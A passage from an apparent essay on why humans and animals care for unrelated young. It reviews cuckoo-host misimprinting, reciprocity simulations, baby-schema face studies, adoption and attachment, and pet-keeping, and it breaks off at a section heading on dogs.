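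Hosts learn what their eggs look like from experience. This is fairly safe even if a cuckoo has laid in the first nest, because most of the eggs are still the host's own. Learning to recognise chicks in the same way would be dangerous, because a young cuckoo is soon alone in the nest. A bird that raised a cuckoo in its first season would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and would later reject its own. Lotem calls this misimprinting, and in the model its harm outweighs the benefit of learning correctly.

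To simplify, suppose that a bird learns what its young look like only from its first brood, and that a cuckoo takes over a nest with chance q in any season. If the bird first raises its own young (chance 1 − q), it gains g by abandoning a cuckoo in a later season (chance q). If it first raises a cuckoo (chance q), it loses V, the value of a brood, by abandoning its own young in a later season (chance 1 − q). For each later season, the expected gain is (1 − q) × q × g and the expected loss is q × (1 − q) × V, so learning is worthwhile only if g is greater than V, however common cuckoos are.

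The benefit of rejecting a young cuckoo will rarely outweigh the risk of abandoning one's own young by mistake. By the time the host could reject the cuckoo, its own brood is already dead, so abandoning the cuckoo only saves some weeks of feeding and perhaps leaves time for another breeding attempt. A host that abandons its own young loses the whole brood. Lotem's model also explains why hosts that do discriminate between chicks are mostly those whose young grow up alongside the parasite's, since their first brood includes their own chicks even when it is parasitized, and they can learn from it what their young look like. The *Vidua* finches of Africa are parasites of this type, and their chicks closely mimic the mouth markings of the host chicks they grow up with.

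Human attachment carries a similar risk. Parents become attached to the particular infant they look after, and usually stay attached whatever the child turns out to look like. If a maternity ward sent a mother home with the wrong baby, she would come to love that baby. A mother whose love faded whenever a child seemed unfamiliar would avoid this error, but she might abandon her own child after an illness or a long absence. The same mechanism could explain a foster carer's growing attachment. The comparison with cuckoos is imperfect, because a foster carer, unlike a warbler, can be told whose baby it is.

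### Kindness to strangers in a modern city

Some biologists think cuckoo hosts still care for cuckoo chicks because selection has not yet caught up with a change in the hosts' circumstances. Dawkins later argued similarly that human kindness follows a rule that suited small groups and now benefits strangers in cities. Researchers call this explanation the mismatch hypothesis. It gained importance when economists found that people in laboratory games often give up money to help anonymous partners they will never deal with again, although standard models of self-interest predicted that they would keep it.

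According to the mismatch hypothesis, generosity to strangers is a maladaptation to modern life, because ancestral humans would seldom have met anyone only once. They therefore evolved no special way of dealing with strangers, on this view, and people still treat a stranger like a neighbour. But foragers must sometimes have met travellers and members of other bands, and mistaking an enemy for a friend could be fatal. People today can also tell strangers from neighbours, and they treat them differently. Someone who lends a ladder to the family next door would not usually lend it to a passing stranger. People's remaining generosity to strangers therefore needs some explanation besides an inability to recognise them.

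Several researchers have therefore proposed that selection between groups, or culture and genes evolving together, gave humans a real concern for people outside their circle of exchange. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, question the assumption these proposals share, that selfishness is always the best policy in a one-off meeting. No one can know for certain that a meeting is a one-off, because the two parties may meet again as long as both are alive.

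Delton and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a population of 500 agents that played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In any single round, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Some pairs met once and others for many rounds. Each agent received a clue about which kind of meeting it was in, but the clues for the two kinds overlapped. Agents that chose to cooperate did so in the first round and then copied their partner's previous move, while agents that chose to cheat did so in every round. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations, with agents reproducing in proportion to their winnings.

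In one set of runs, the agents drew the best conclusion from the clue, and selection determined how often they cooperated when they believed a meeting was a one-off. In another, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection determined how much evidence it took to convince them that they would not meet again. Selection favoured generosity in both, and agents came to cooperate even when they had good evidence that they would get nothing in return.

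Suppose that cooperating takes 1 unit from the giver and brings the partner 3, and that a repeated meeting lasts ten rounds. With a willing partner, an agent who cooperates in every round earns 20, while one who cheats gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cheating by mistake in a repeated meeting therefore loses 17, while cooperating by mistake in a one-off meeting loses only 1. Cooperation is the better bet whenever the chance of meeting again is more than 1 in 18, so even an agent who is 90 per cent sure that it will never see the other again should cooperate.

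The biologists McNally and Tanner criticised the simulation in a comment about flexible strategies and forgiveness. In their reply, Delton and colleagues (2011) maintained their general conclusion that selection should favour generosity wherever cooperation is profitable and agents are unsure whether a meeting is a one-off. They added that a mind that is generous without expecting any return is "anything but Machiavellian".

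If this is right, generosity to strangers would have benefited the giver in the ancestral world too, and modern life did not create it. The mismatch hypothesis may still be partly correct. Foragers travelled on foot through thinly populated country, where they might well meet a stranger again. People in a large city do not meet most strangers again, so a level of generosity that suited foragers would now lead to many more favours that are never returned.

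Neither argument does much to explain care for people who cannot repay, since every simulated agent could return a favour if it met its partner again. Tooby and Cosmides, who both worked on the simulation, had already argued in their comparison with bankers that selection should make people attend closely to whether someone can repay. Their argument counts against a possible explanation, that people never evolved to consider this because nearly everyone in the past could repay.

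### When a mistake is part of the rule

Delton and colleagues call generosity in one-off meetings a "necessary byproduct" of selection for reciprocity, although selection in their simulation adjusted how generous the agents were. Both descriptions are accurate. A favour to a stranger who never returns earns the giver nothing, so such favours are not why selection kept the rule that produces them. But a rule strict enough to prevent such favours would do worse.

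The useful comparison is therefore between the existing rule and a narrower one, under the conditions in which the existing rule evolved. If people following the narrower rule would have left fewer descendants, selection favoured the existing rule despite its errors, as it favours the rule that leads hosts to feed cuckoos in Lotem's model. If they would have left just as many, because the situation in which the rules differ hardly ever arose, selection did not shape the rule for that situation, and care there is a by-product in the ordinary sense. If misdirected care was common among ancestral humans and substantially reduced the carers' own reproduction but persisted anyway, it probably had some benefit the comparison omits, such as the survival of cousins or help from a grateful group.

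Researchers can seldom decide between these possibilities by watching the behaviour. In *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues argue that what looks like misdirected care may raise, lower or have no effect on the carer's reproductive success, and that biologists should not call it maladaptive until they have measured how often it happens and what effects it has. For humans, the relevant frequency and effects are those of the past. *When parental care hurts* (2025), a paper on parents who do too much for their children, extends the usual definition of parental care to include behaviour that helped offspring in ancestral conditions but no longer does.

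A well-tuned rule should at least become stricter as mistakes become more harmful, as the gulls' rule does. If human care followed the same pattern, people would comfort almost any crying baby but be much more reluctant to give one a home. Many people do behave this way, but the foster carer does not. The error-cost model explains why she picked the boy up on the first evening much better than why she still gets up for him in the sixth week. By then she has had time to become attached to him, and attachment, once formed, may no longer depend on whose child he is.

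## Unrelated infants: do infant-like cues produce the care?

An unrelated baby should be the easiest case for the by-product view, because he has every feature on Lorenz's list, cries, and needs what a carer's own baby would need. If those features prompt the care, changing them should change how ready adults are to look after him. Psychologists have tested this by altering photographs of babies, but they have mostly recorded ratings, key presses and brain activity rather than sustained care, such as a foster carer getting up at night for six weeks.

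### Altering a baby's face

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2009 as *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*. They started with photographs of white babies aged 7 to 13 months with neutral expressions, and measured 40 faces to find the normal range of six features, such as face width and eye width relative to face width. They then used morphing software to make two new versions of 17 of the babies, one with a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and the other with the reverse. To keep the faces looking normal, they kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average.

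The participants were students in Philadelphia with an average age of 19. Each saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each. One group rated how cute each baby was, and the other rated how much each baby made them want to take care of it. Of the 122 students, the researchers excluded 16, mostly for using drugs or psychiatric medication, which left 62 in the first group and 44 in the second.

Ratings of cuteness and of the desire to care for the baby both rose with the baby schema. Men and women did not differ in how cute they found the babies, but differed slightly in how much they wanted to care for them. Women gave the most infantile faces higher caretaking ratings than the unaltered ones, while men rated these two about the same. Both sexes gave the least infantile faces the lowest caretaking ratings.

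Because the same baby appears in all three versions, hair, eye colour and symmetry cannot explain the result. But the students knew they would see each baby in several versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Choosing a rating of four instead of three also did not commit a student to doing anything.

### Reward in the brain

The same team then scanned the brains of 16 women aged 20 to 28, none of whom had given birth, while they rated the 51 faces for cuteness (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*). The nucleus accumbens, the part of the reward system in which mice release dopamine when they groom pups or comfort adults, responded more strongly to the most infantile faces than to the unaltered or least infantile ones. Its responses to those two versions did not clearly differ.

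Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had a neurobiological explanation for "the urge to care for anything that resembles a baby", which goes well beyond what they measured. The nucleus accumbens becomes active when people anticipate many kinds of reward, so its activity suggests that the women enjoyed looking at these faces or wanted to see more of them. It is much weaker evidence that they would have taken on the work of caring for a baby. All 16 women had babysat or grown up with a younger sibling, so the scans cannot show that the response is unlearned.

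Two later studies did not reproduce the brain result. Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, gave a very similar task to 23 young women without children, once after a nasal spray of oxytocin and once after a placebo. The women again rated the more infantile babies as cuter. But the baby faces produced no significant activity in the nucleus accumbens, and the amygdala responded more to the least infantile faces than to the most infantile. Bos and colleagues suggest that the brain responses may have reflected how noticeable a face was as well as how rewarding it was. They had expected oxytocin to strengthen the response to babies, but it weakened the response in several regions linked to reward. Endendijk, Smit and colleagues (2020), in *What a cute baby!*, gave the same task to 23 mothers and found that changing the baby schema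 made no difference to their brain responses.

These studies are small, and a failure to replicate in 23 women does not refute a finding in 16. Motherhood might explain the result in one of them, but not in the study by Bos and colleagues. Hormonal contraception does not easily explain that result either. All the women in that study were using it, but so were 11 of the original 16. The effect on ratings seems solid, but the effect on the reward system remains uncertain.

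Both later studies found instead that the response depended on the adult. Women who scored higher on the nurturing scale of the questionnaire that Schaller uses had stronger responses in the putamen, another region involved in reward, to baby faces of every kind. In the women without children, the correlation was 0.60 after the placebo. With only 23 people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.25 and 0.8. Even a correlation at the lower end would mean that some people respond more to any baby, which might help to explain why some women foster and others do not.

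Part of the effect of altering the faces may come from people being put off by a baby who looks slightly wrong, rather than drawn to a more babyish one. In the ratings that Bos and colleagues collected, the women gave the unaltered babies an average of 1.90 for cuteness on a scale from 1 to 3. Making the faces more infantile raised this only to 2.01, while making them less infantile lowered it to 1.44. The men in Philadelphia showed the same lopsided pattern when they rated their wish to give care. Ordinary babies may already be close to as appealing as a baby can be. A separate group of raters also found the least infantile faces less typical.

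### A seventh of a second

Another line of research compares babies with adults. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, complain that researchers use the term "baby schema" for both differences between babies and adults and differences among babies. People can respond to one kind of difference without responding to the other. For example, they might respond to all babies in a way they never respond to adults, yet care little about the exact size of a baby's eyes.

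Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008), in *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, studied 12 adults, nine of them without children, using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and can time that activity to within a few milliseconds. The participants pressed a button when a small red cross turned green. In between, they saw the faces of 13 babies and 13 adults, smiling, neutral or sad, for 300 milliseconds each. The task did not require them to pay attention to the faces. The researchers matched the baby and adult faces for emotional expression, size and brightness, and the participants found the two sets equally attractive.

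About 130 milliseconds after a baby's face appeared, activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps track how rewarding things are. Adult faces did not produce this rise. A face-recognition area further back in the brain began to respond differently to baby and adult faces only at about 165 milliseconds. Excluding the three participants who were parents did not change the results.

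A response this fast almost certainly comes before any conscious decision, but it need not be innate, as Kringelbach and colleagues acknowledge. Fluent readers also recognise words in a fraction of a second, and they had to learn to read. The detailed timing also comes from only eight of the participants, whom the researchers scanned on a newer machine. But later work with the same technique found a similar response at 140 milliseconds, which was weaker when the baby had a cleft lip. Babies' cries seem to produce a similarly fast response. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports that the brains of adults without children distinguished a baby's cry from an adult's within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in regions involved in emotion and movement as well as hearing. The evidence that the brain responds differently to babies at a very early stage is therefore stronger than the evidence that a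 rounder baby produces more activity in the reward system.

Studies of children do not settle whether the response is learned. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, children aged three to six look longer at the more infantile version of a face. But babies aged three and a half months and six months look longer at adults than at other babies. One study found that children aged seven to ten already preferred babies to adults, while another found no such preference until 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. A late start would not rule out an evolved response, since some evolved traits, such as beards, also appear late, but it would give experience and culture many years to shape the response.

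It is also unclear how far back in evolution the response goes. Infants of all five great ape species that researchers have measured, including humans, have relatively large, low-set eyes and round faces. Marmosets learned to press a lever to see a model newborn, but chimpanzees in a similar test did not. When chimpanzees judge age from a face, they seem to rely more on its colour than its shape. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study testing whether an animal with a more infantile face gets more care from its own species. They suggest that strong sensitivity to such faces may be peculiar to humans, and that selection favoured it because human babies need so much care from so many people.

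In both of its 2009 papers, Glocker's team offers Hrdy's account of cooperative breeding as one interpretation of its results. On that account, a cute face recruits any available carer, related or not. Dawkins would interpret the same results as adults applying a parental rule to the wrong baby. An experiment can show that infant-like cues affect adults who are not the baby's parents without showing whether selection ever favoured that effect. Both views accept that the effect exists, so the evidence from faces cannot decide between them.

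### Looking, promising and paying

Key-press experiments measure how much people want to look at a baby, which is different from saying they would care for it or giving something up for it. In *The Motivational Salience of Infant Faces Is Similar for Men and Women*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2011) showed the faces of 35 babies and 35 adults to 71 people aged 17 to 24 with little or no experience of looking after infants. Each face stayed on the screen for five seconds unless the participant repeatedly pressed one key to keep it there longer or another to remove it sooner.

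Participants worked to look longer at the babies with the most infantile features. The photographs were unaltered, so the effect does not depend on morphing software. Women rated the babies as more attractive than men did, but men worked just as hard to see them. *Gender Differences in the Motivational Processing of Babies* (Yamamoto, Ariely and colleagues, 2009) also found that men and women made a similar effort to keep looking at normal-looking babies. *Aesthetic and Incentive Salience of Cute Infant Faces* reports the same preference for cuter babies, again with no difference between the groups it compared.

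One result from Parsons and colleagues is rather awkward for Lorenz. Overall, their participants looked no longer at babies than at adults of average attractiveness. Babies' faces evidently interested these participants, who were about 20, no more than the faces of people their own age. The researchers warn that their findings do not imply that more attractive infants will receive more responsive care. The effort was also trivial, because the task lasted the same total time whatever the participants pressed.

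Evidence that people will make sacrifices in response to infant-like cues is scarcer and less direct. *Who tugs at our heart strings?* describes a test from 2009 in which researchers scattered 240 wallets around Edinburgh, some of them containing a photograph. Finders handed in 88 per cent of the wallets with a picture of a baby, 53 per cent of those with a puppy, 48 per cent of those with a family and 28 per cent of those with an elderly couple. These differences are very large, and handing in a wallet takes time and means giving up whatever is in it. If only need mattered, finders should have handed in more of the wallets showing the elderly couple. But the wallet would go back to its owner, not to the baby, so finders may have been moved by the thought of a tired young parent searching for it rather than by the baby's features.

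In eight experiments by Wolf, Thorne and colleagues with 2,054 adults, participants who had just done a task that made them think about children attached more importance to prosocial values, such as helpfulness. The researchers also observed a charity collection on a shopping street in Bath, for a cause unrelated to children. According to the University of Bath's *Being around children makes adults more generous say researchers*, passers-by made about one donation every ten minutes when only adults were around, and about two when there were as many children as adults. Busier periods did not account for the difference, but the researchers could not randomise when children were present. Adults may also behave better when children are watching, as they do when they wait for the green man at a crossing.

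| Study | Who or what | Measure | Effect of infant-like cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kringelbach and colleagues | 12 adults | Brain activity | Early response to babies, none to adults |
| Glocker and colleagues (scans) | 16 women | Brain activity | Stronger reward response, not found again in two later studies |
| Parsons and colleagues | 71 adults | Wanting to look | Longer looking at the most infantile babies |
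| Glocker and colleagues (ratings) | 44 students | Saying one would like to care | Higher ratings |
| Edinburgh wallets | 240 wallets | Bearing a small cost | Far more returned with a baby's photograph |
| Wolf and colleagues (street) | Passers-by | Bearing a small cost | About twice as many donations with children nearby |

In every study in which people gave something up, someone other than the baby benefited, and no one gave up more than a few seconds in any study that varied the baby's own face.

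Studies of real babies and their carers partly fill this gap. Kawaguchi and Waller cite one in which mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive infants spent more of their time on routine care. In another, premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive did better in hospital, but healthier babies probably look better and would have done better anyway, so cause and effect are hard to separate. In the study of mothers, the less attractive babies got less play but were still fed and changed, so a baby's looks may affect how much his carers enjoy him more than whether they look after him.

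### From a first response to long-term care

An adopted child loses his infantile features over eighteen years of care, which raises a problem that experiments with photographs cannot address. By ten he has a longer face and a larger nose, and by fifteen he may be taller than the woman who adopted him. If his baby face had been sustaining her care, she should have lost interest years before he grew up.

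The child's cues are also usually missing when people decide to adopt or foster. Most apply before they have seen the child, and an agency has to approve them first. The foster carer was already waiting for a baby when this one was born, so his face cannot be why she volunteered. Some people ask for older children, who have fewer infant-like features.

Adoption by other animals suggests that the adult's own state may matter as much as the infant's appearance. The bereaved monkeys that puzzled Dawkins and the emperor penguins that Hamilton hesitated to call mistaken had recently lost their own young. The male glassfrogs that accepted strangers' eggs already had eggs to guard. In each case the adult was ready to care before the new infant arrived. People who want a child may be similarly ready to care for one. Dawkins compared kindness to strangers with sex using contraception, but the comparison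 fits adoption better. Selection could have given people a desire to raise children regardless of whose they are, because the children within reach were mostly their own.

Whether an animal's adoption is a mistake at all depends on relatedness. Imagine a mother with n young who finds an orphan. If she takes it in, its chance of survival rises from zero to 0.3, but the extra mouth lowers the chance of each of her own young by 0.05. Assume that every survivor will go on to breed equally well. Her own young carry half her genes, so by Hamilton's reasoning adoption pays when

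r × 0.3 > 0.5 × 0.05n

where r is her relatedness to the orphan. For a niece, r is 1/4, and adopting pays if the mother has one or two young of her own but not if she has four. For an orphaned full sister, r is 1/2, and it pays with up to five. For a stranger it never pays. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show what to look for. A species whose members adopt close relatives, and do so mainly when they have few young to feed, is behaving as kin selection predicts, and nothing has misfired. Adoption of unrelated young supports the by-product view only if the adopter gets nothing else out of it, such as practice or an ally.

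### Attachment through contact

Attachment, which grows through contact, is the most likely link between a first tender response and years of care. Virgin rats grow attached to pups they live with, and contact may also explain why some of the siblings Lieberman and colleagues questioned helped each other more the longer they had lived together.

Studies of human carers are consistent with this idea but do not prove it. *Neurocognitive processing of infant stimuli in mothers and non-mothers* found that mothers' brains responded more strongly to their own infant's face than to an unknown infant's in several regions, including the insula and the amygdala. A mother's own infant is both her relative and the baby she knows best, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of genetic relatedness from that of familiarity. Families in which a parent has no genetic link to the child would be more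 informative. *Attentional bias to infant faces might be associated with previous care experiences* (Gemignani, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) studied 76 mothers in same-sex couples and found a possible link between how involved they were in childcare and how strongly infant faces held their attention. Involvement might increase this attention, or mothers who already notice babies more might choose to do more childcare.

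Foster mothers are even closer to the case that needs explaining. Endendijk and colleagues mention a 2013 study that compared foster mothers' brain responses to infant faces with their emotional involvement with their foster child and found no significant association. One null result is weak evidence. Still, if the quick response to a baby's face sustained a foster mother's care, a stronger response should go with a closer relationship. The attachment account gives no particular reason to expect this, because by then she is responding to a child she knows.

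Attachment also reduces the number of mistakes to explain. The process errs only once, when an adoptive father becomes attached to a child who is not genetically his. After that, he gives ordinary parental care, and genetic parents don't recheck whose child they have every day either. Without attachment, he would have to mistake the child for his own every day of her childhood.

But contact alone cannot produce a parent's commitment. Babysitters, teachers and nursery staff spend thousands of hours with small children and become fond of them without committing to raise them. If time together were enough, shared childcare would have been ruinous for human ancestors, because every helper would have taken on a parent's full duties. Something else must lead an adult to treat a child as their own to raise, perhaps being the person the child depends on at night, or having decided to be that person.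 Because raising a child is such a heavy burden, full commitment to unrelated children must have been rare among ancestral humans, or have brought their carers some benefit.

### Knowing that the child is not one's own

One objection is that adoptive parents know the child is not biologically theirs, and many tell the child, so they are not providing care by mistake.

This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to feelings. Someone behind a strong railing at the top of a tower can be certain that she will not fall and still feel afraid. The answers about adopted siblings suggest that attachment can also persist regardless of what a person knows about kinship.

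The objection is much stronger when applied to the decision to adopt. That decision involves comparing possible futures, persuading a partner, satisfying officials and making a promise that still binds years later, after the initial tenderness has faded. No infant-like cue triggers all of these steps. Batson's account fits the decision better than Lorenz's because it does not rely on the child's looks. But people also adopt for religious or moral reasons, and laws and customs determine who may adopt and what they owe the child afterwards. Parental psychology can explain why a promise to raise a child is easier to keep than a promise to visit a distant cousin every night, but it explains less well why people make the promise.

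Stepfamilies can help separate some of these influences, though imperfectly. A stepfather, like an adoptive father, knows that the child is not genetically his. But he has usually chosen the mother rather than the child, may meet the child long after infancy, and may share the role with a living father. If stepparents gave less care than adoptive parents, the difference would have to come from choice, early contact, or how agencies select adoptive parents, since neither group is genetically related to the child. If stepparents gave less care than genetic parents, the lack of genetic relatedness would be only one of several possible explanations.

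A fairer test compares an adopted child and a genetic child whom the same parents have raised from birth. The home and the years of contact are much the same, so the children differ mainly in whether the parents know them to be genetically their own. Equal care would suggest that attachment and commitment can account for nearly all parental care. If the parents consistently favoured the child they had conceived, that would suggest that contact is not enough and that knowledge of kinship matters. The comparison could still mislead, because parents may give more to whichever child needs more help, and an adopted child who had a hard start may need a lot.

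## Pets and other animals: misfire, exploitation or exchange?

Many owners feed, wash and comfort their dogs much as they would a child, and grieve when the dogs die, though they know a dog is not a baby. In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), the British psychologist John Archer argued that pets get this care by exploiting responses that evolved for relationships between people, mainly those between parents and children. On his account, the parental response misfires, as Dawkins supposed, and the animals that trigger it flourish as a result.

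*Reigning cats and dogs* (Archer, 1997) describes three kinds of lasting relationship between species. Both species may benefit, one may benefit without harming the other, or one may benefit in a way that harms the other, which biologists call social parasitism. Archer thinks pets are social parasites. Domestic dogs and cats have reproduced far more successfully than their wild ancestors, while their owners have given them money, time and affection that could have gone to children or other relatives. He expects this loss to matter most where resources are scarce.

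Archer calls pets the cuckoos in our nests, though he thinks a better parallel is *Atemeles pubicollis*, a small beetle that lives in ants' nests. Ants recognise one another by a few signals of touch and smell. The beetle imitates these, so the ants accept it and look after it. Archer argues that pets have a similar though weaker effect on people, through the features on Lorenz's list. Both the beetle and the dog can have these effects without intending to.

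An appealing face only starts the relationship. The animal also has to be safe and trainable, and owners then bond with it by talking to it, playing with it and believing that it understands them. Archer thinks that once owners are attached, they will go on caring for a pet that has become a burden on the family. This attachment matters more than an appealing face for the arthritic dog, which lost its puppy face years ago.

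Calling pets parasites implies that they reduce their owners' reproductive success, and Archer has little evidence that they do. He says that anyone who thinks pets benefit their owners must show that owners reproduce more successfully than other people. By the same standard, he would have to show that they reproduce less successfully. The American psychologist Harold Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, knew of no study that had tested either claim. The comparison with cuckoos also exaggerates the likely harm, since a young cuckoo destroys its host's whole brood, while a dog that lives on scraps takes very little.

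### What owners might get back

Other researchers think pets repay their owners. Scientific American's *The Animal Connection* describes the anthropologist Pat Shipman's argument that people domesticated animals as living tools, and that the benefits outweighed the diseases the animals brought. Dogs are the best example, since they hunt, herd and guard.

If care for dogs is an exchange, people should treat dogs better where the dogs do more work. Chira, Kirby and colleagues (2023), in *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample*, tested this with ethnographic records from 124 societies. They looked at five main jobs: hunting, guarding people and property, guarding herds, herding, and carrying or pulling loads. Where dogs did more of these jobs, people were more likely to care for them and to treat them as persons, for example by naming or mourning them, and less likely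 to neglect or abuse them.

This is good evidence that usefulness affects treatment, though the measure of care is slightly biased towards that result, because Chira and colleagues counted training as care and working dogs need training. We also cannot tell from the records whether people grew fond of dogs because the dogs worked, or found more work for dogs they already kept close.

Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, questioned owners of hunting dogs in Germany, Madagascar, Mongolia, Peru and Vanuatu. All of them said they enjoyed having their dog around at least some of the time. The Peruvian owners reported the weakest relationships with their dogs, which Bräuer and colleagues connect with hunters there sometimes hunting without dogs. But German hunters sometimes hunt without dogs too, and they rated their relationships significantly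 higher than the Peruvians did.

If people care for dogs in exchange for work, they should also stop when the dog can no longer work. The Nuaulu of Indonesia name their hunting dogs, but they may leave an injured or unproductive dog to die. This is roughly the "hardhearted abandonment" that Tooby and Cosmides thought pure exchange would produce. But the man who carries his old guard dog up and down the stairs still cares for it after its working life has ended.

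Pets could in principle repay their owners even now by improving their health. Herzog describes a 1980 study in which heart attack patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year, and later studies that linked pets with lower blood pressure and less loneliness. But other surveys found more depression, anxiety and insomnia among pet owners, and Herzog found no evidence that owners live longer. More than 85,000 Americans a year are seriously injured tripping over their pets. Even a real benefit to heart patients would have had little effect on selection, because most people who have heart attacks have already had their children.

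The old dog's owner would probably say that he gets company. In a review, McConnell (2025) argues that pets give people considerable social support and that owners typically see them as family. This can be true even if company does not explain how the care evolved, because feeling supported repays the owner in the evolutionary sense only if it helps him or his relatives to reproduce. We would also need to explain why a dog's company is comforting, and Archer's answer is that it triggers responses that evolved for human companions. The comfort may therefore be how the owner experiences the misfire, rather than a separate explanation for the care.

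Keeping a pet might also signal that the owner would be a good parent. In an experiment that Herzog describes, a handsome man asked 240 women in a shopping centre for their phone numbers. About 10 per cent agreed when he was alone and 30 per cent when he had a dog with him. But a friendly dog may simply make a strange man seem less threatening. A wish to impress strangers also doesn't easily explain why owners clean up after incontinent dogs at home, where no strangers see them do it.

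### The Kayla experiment

On Batson's account, people will care for others without repayment if they notice a need and value the welfare of whoever has it. He and his colleagues tested this account in a 2005 experiment, which he describes in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*. Women at the University of Kansas read what they thought was a pilot article for the student newspaper, about a student volunteer who helped Kayla with exercises after she badly broke her leg. The versions differed only in whether Kayla was a student, a child, a dog or a puppy. The women then rated how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much empathic concern they felt for her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

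| Kayla | Mean empathic concern |
|---|---|
| 20-year-old student | 4.25 |
| 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The women felt significantly less concern for the student than for the three-year-old, the dog or the puppy, even though they rated her as the most similar to themselves, far more so than either animal. This counts against the common assumption that we feel for others to the extent that we see ourselves in them. Batson concludes that concern depends on how much the one in need resembles a child in one's care, which would explain why the three-year-old came first and why both animals came ahead of a fellow student.

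On a simple version of Lorenz's view, the puppy should have aroused more concern than the grown dog, because a puppy has a rounder head and clumsier movements. But its mean score was 0.38 lower. Batson does not report whether the difference was significant, and it may be due to chance. The women were also responding to a story, so they had to imagine any infant-like features. Still, the result gives no sign that they felt more concern for the dog when it was younger.

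Batson can say that a pet of any age depends on its owner as a child does, but the women may have been responding to helplessness without any parental feeling. A student can understand why her leg hurts and phone a friend, while a toddler or a dog can do neither. If the women felt more concern for those less able to cope, they would also have felt the least for the student. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a recipient who is helpless but not at all like a child.

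In a comment on Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal agreed that such concern could plausibly have originated in parental care, but argued that its extension to unrelated adults still required some survival advantage. Batson replied that the extension required only that selection had not acted strongly against it. For pets, this weaker condition seems enough. If most dogs in the past lived on scraps and slept outside, fondness for them would have done little harm to people's children.

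### Kittens, eyebrows and shelter dogs

Other experiments vary the animal's appearance directly. In 2009 Sherman, Haidt and Coan showed people without children pictures of either kittens and puppies or grown cats and dogs. Those who saw the young animals did better at a task that required careful movements, as if they were preparing to handle something fragile. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes a follow-up by the psychologist Hiroshi Nittono, in which pictures of baby animals made students quicker and more precise with tweezers, while pictures of adult animals did not. But the baby pictures also made students faster at a visual search, which involves no handling, so they may sharpen attention in general. In either case, the young of other species affect people in a way that adults of the same species do not.

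Adoption from animal shelters is a better test of long-term care, because whoever takes a dog home takes on years of work and expense. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, found that dogs were adopted sooner if they often raised their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes look bigger and their faces more infantile. No other facial movement had this effect.

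This result matters because the experiments with babies' faces in the previous section involved no such commitment. It is still a correlation. *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues, 2021) reports that the eyebrow movement accompanies movements of the eyes. A dog that raises its eyebrows a lot may therefore be one that looks around a lot, and visitors may like an alert dog. The expression also resembles human sadness. And like the foster carer who volunteered before the baby was born, most visitors had presumably decided to get a dog before they saw the dog's expression.

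In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) proposed that humans had, perhaps unconsciously, cared more for dogs that could raise their inner eyebrows, so the muscle that makes this movement spread. They dissected six dogs and four grey wolves. The muscle was routinely present in the dogs, but the wolves had only scant fibres or a tendon in its place. The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood nearby. The typical dog raised its eyebrows ten times and the typical wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements.

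That would make the muscle something like the beetle's imitation of ant signals, but later anatomical work has undermined the idea. Researchers have found the muscle in coyotes, foxes and African wild dogs. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports it in all 12 animals dissected from four wild South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs some 9 to 10 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that the muscle is old and grey wolves have largely lost it.

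The evidence that dogs use the expression to communicate is also mixed. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017) reported that dogs raised their eyebrows more when a person was facing them. *Audience effect on domestic dogs' behavioural displays and facial expressions* (2022) found no significant difference between its test conditions. *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions* (Hobkirk and Twiss, 2024) found that wolves' faces reveal their emotions more reliably than dogs' faces. This counts against selection for expressive faces, but not against selection for infantile ones, since a flat, round face might attract care and still be hard to read.

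Dogs look at people more than wolves do, and this may matter more than their eyebrows. Kaminski and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Nagasawa's team, in which mutual gaze seemed to raise oxytocin in both dog and owner and so encourage more gazing. The team found no such loop between people and wolves. Other researchers have suggested that the effect in owners may occur mainly in women. But oxytocin is a poor guide to whether a bond has parental origins, as the voles without oxytocin receptors showed.

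Dogs may also have acquired puppyish features without any selection for attracting human care. Waller and colleagues describe an alternative history in which wolves scavenged near human camps if they could tolerate people, and selection against aggression produced the puppyish features as a side effect. Dogs would then have benefited from human parental responses by luck, at least at first.

### Why some societies dote on dogs and others beat them

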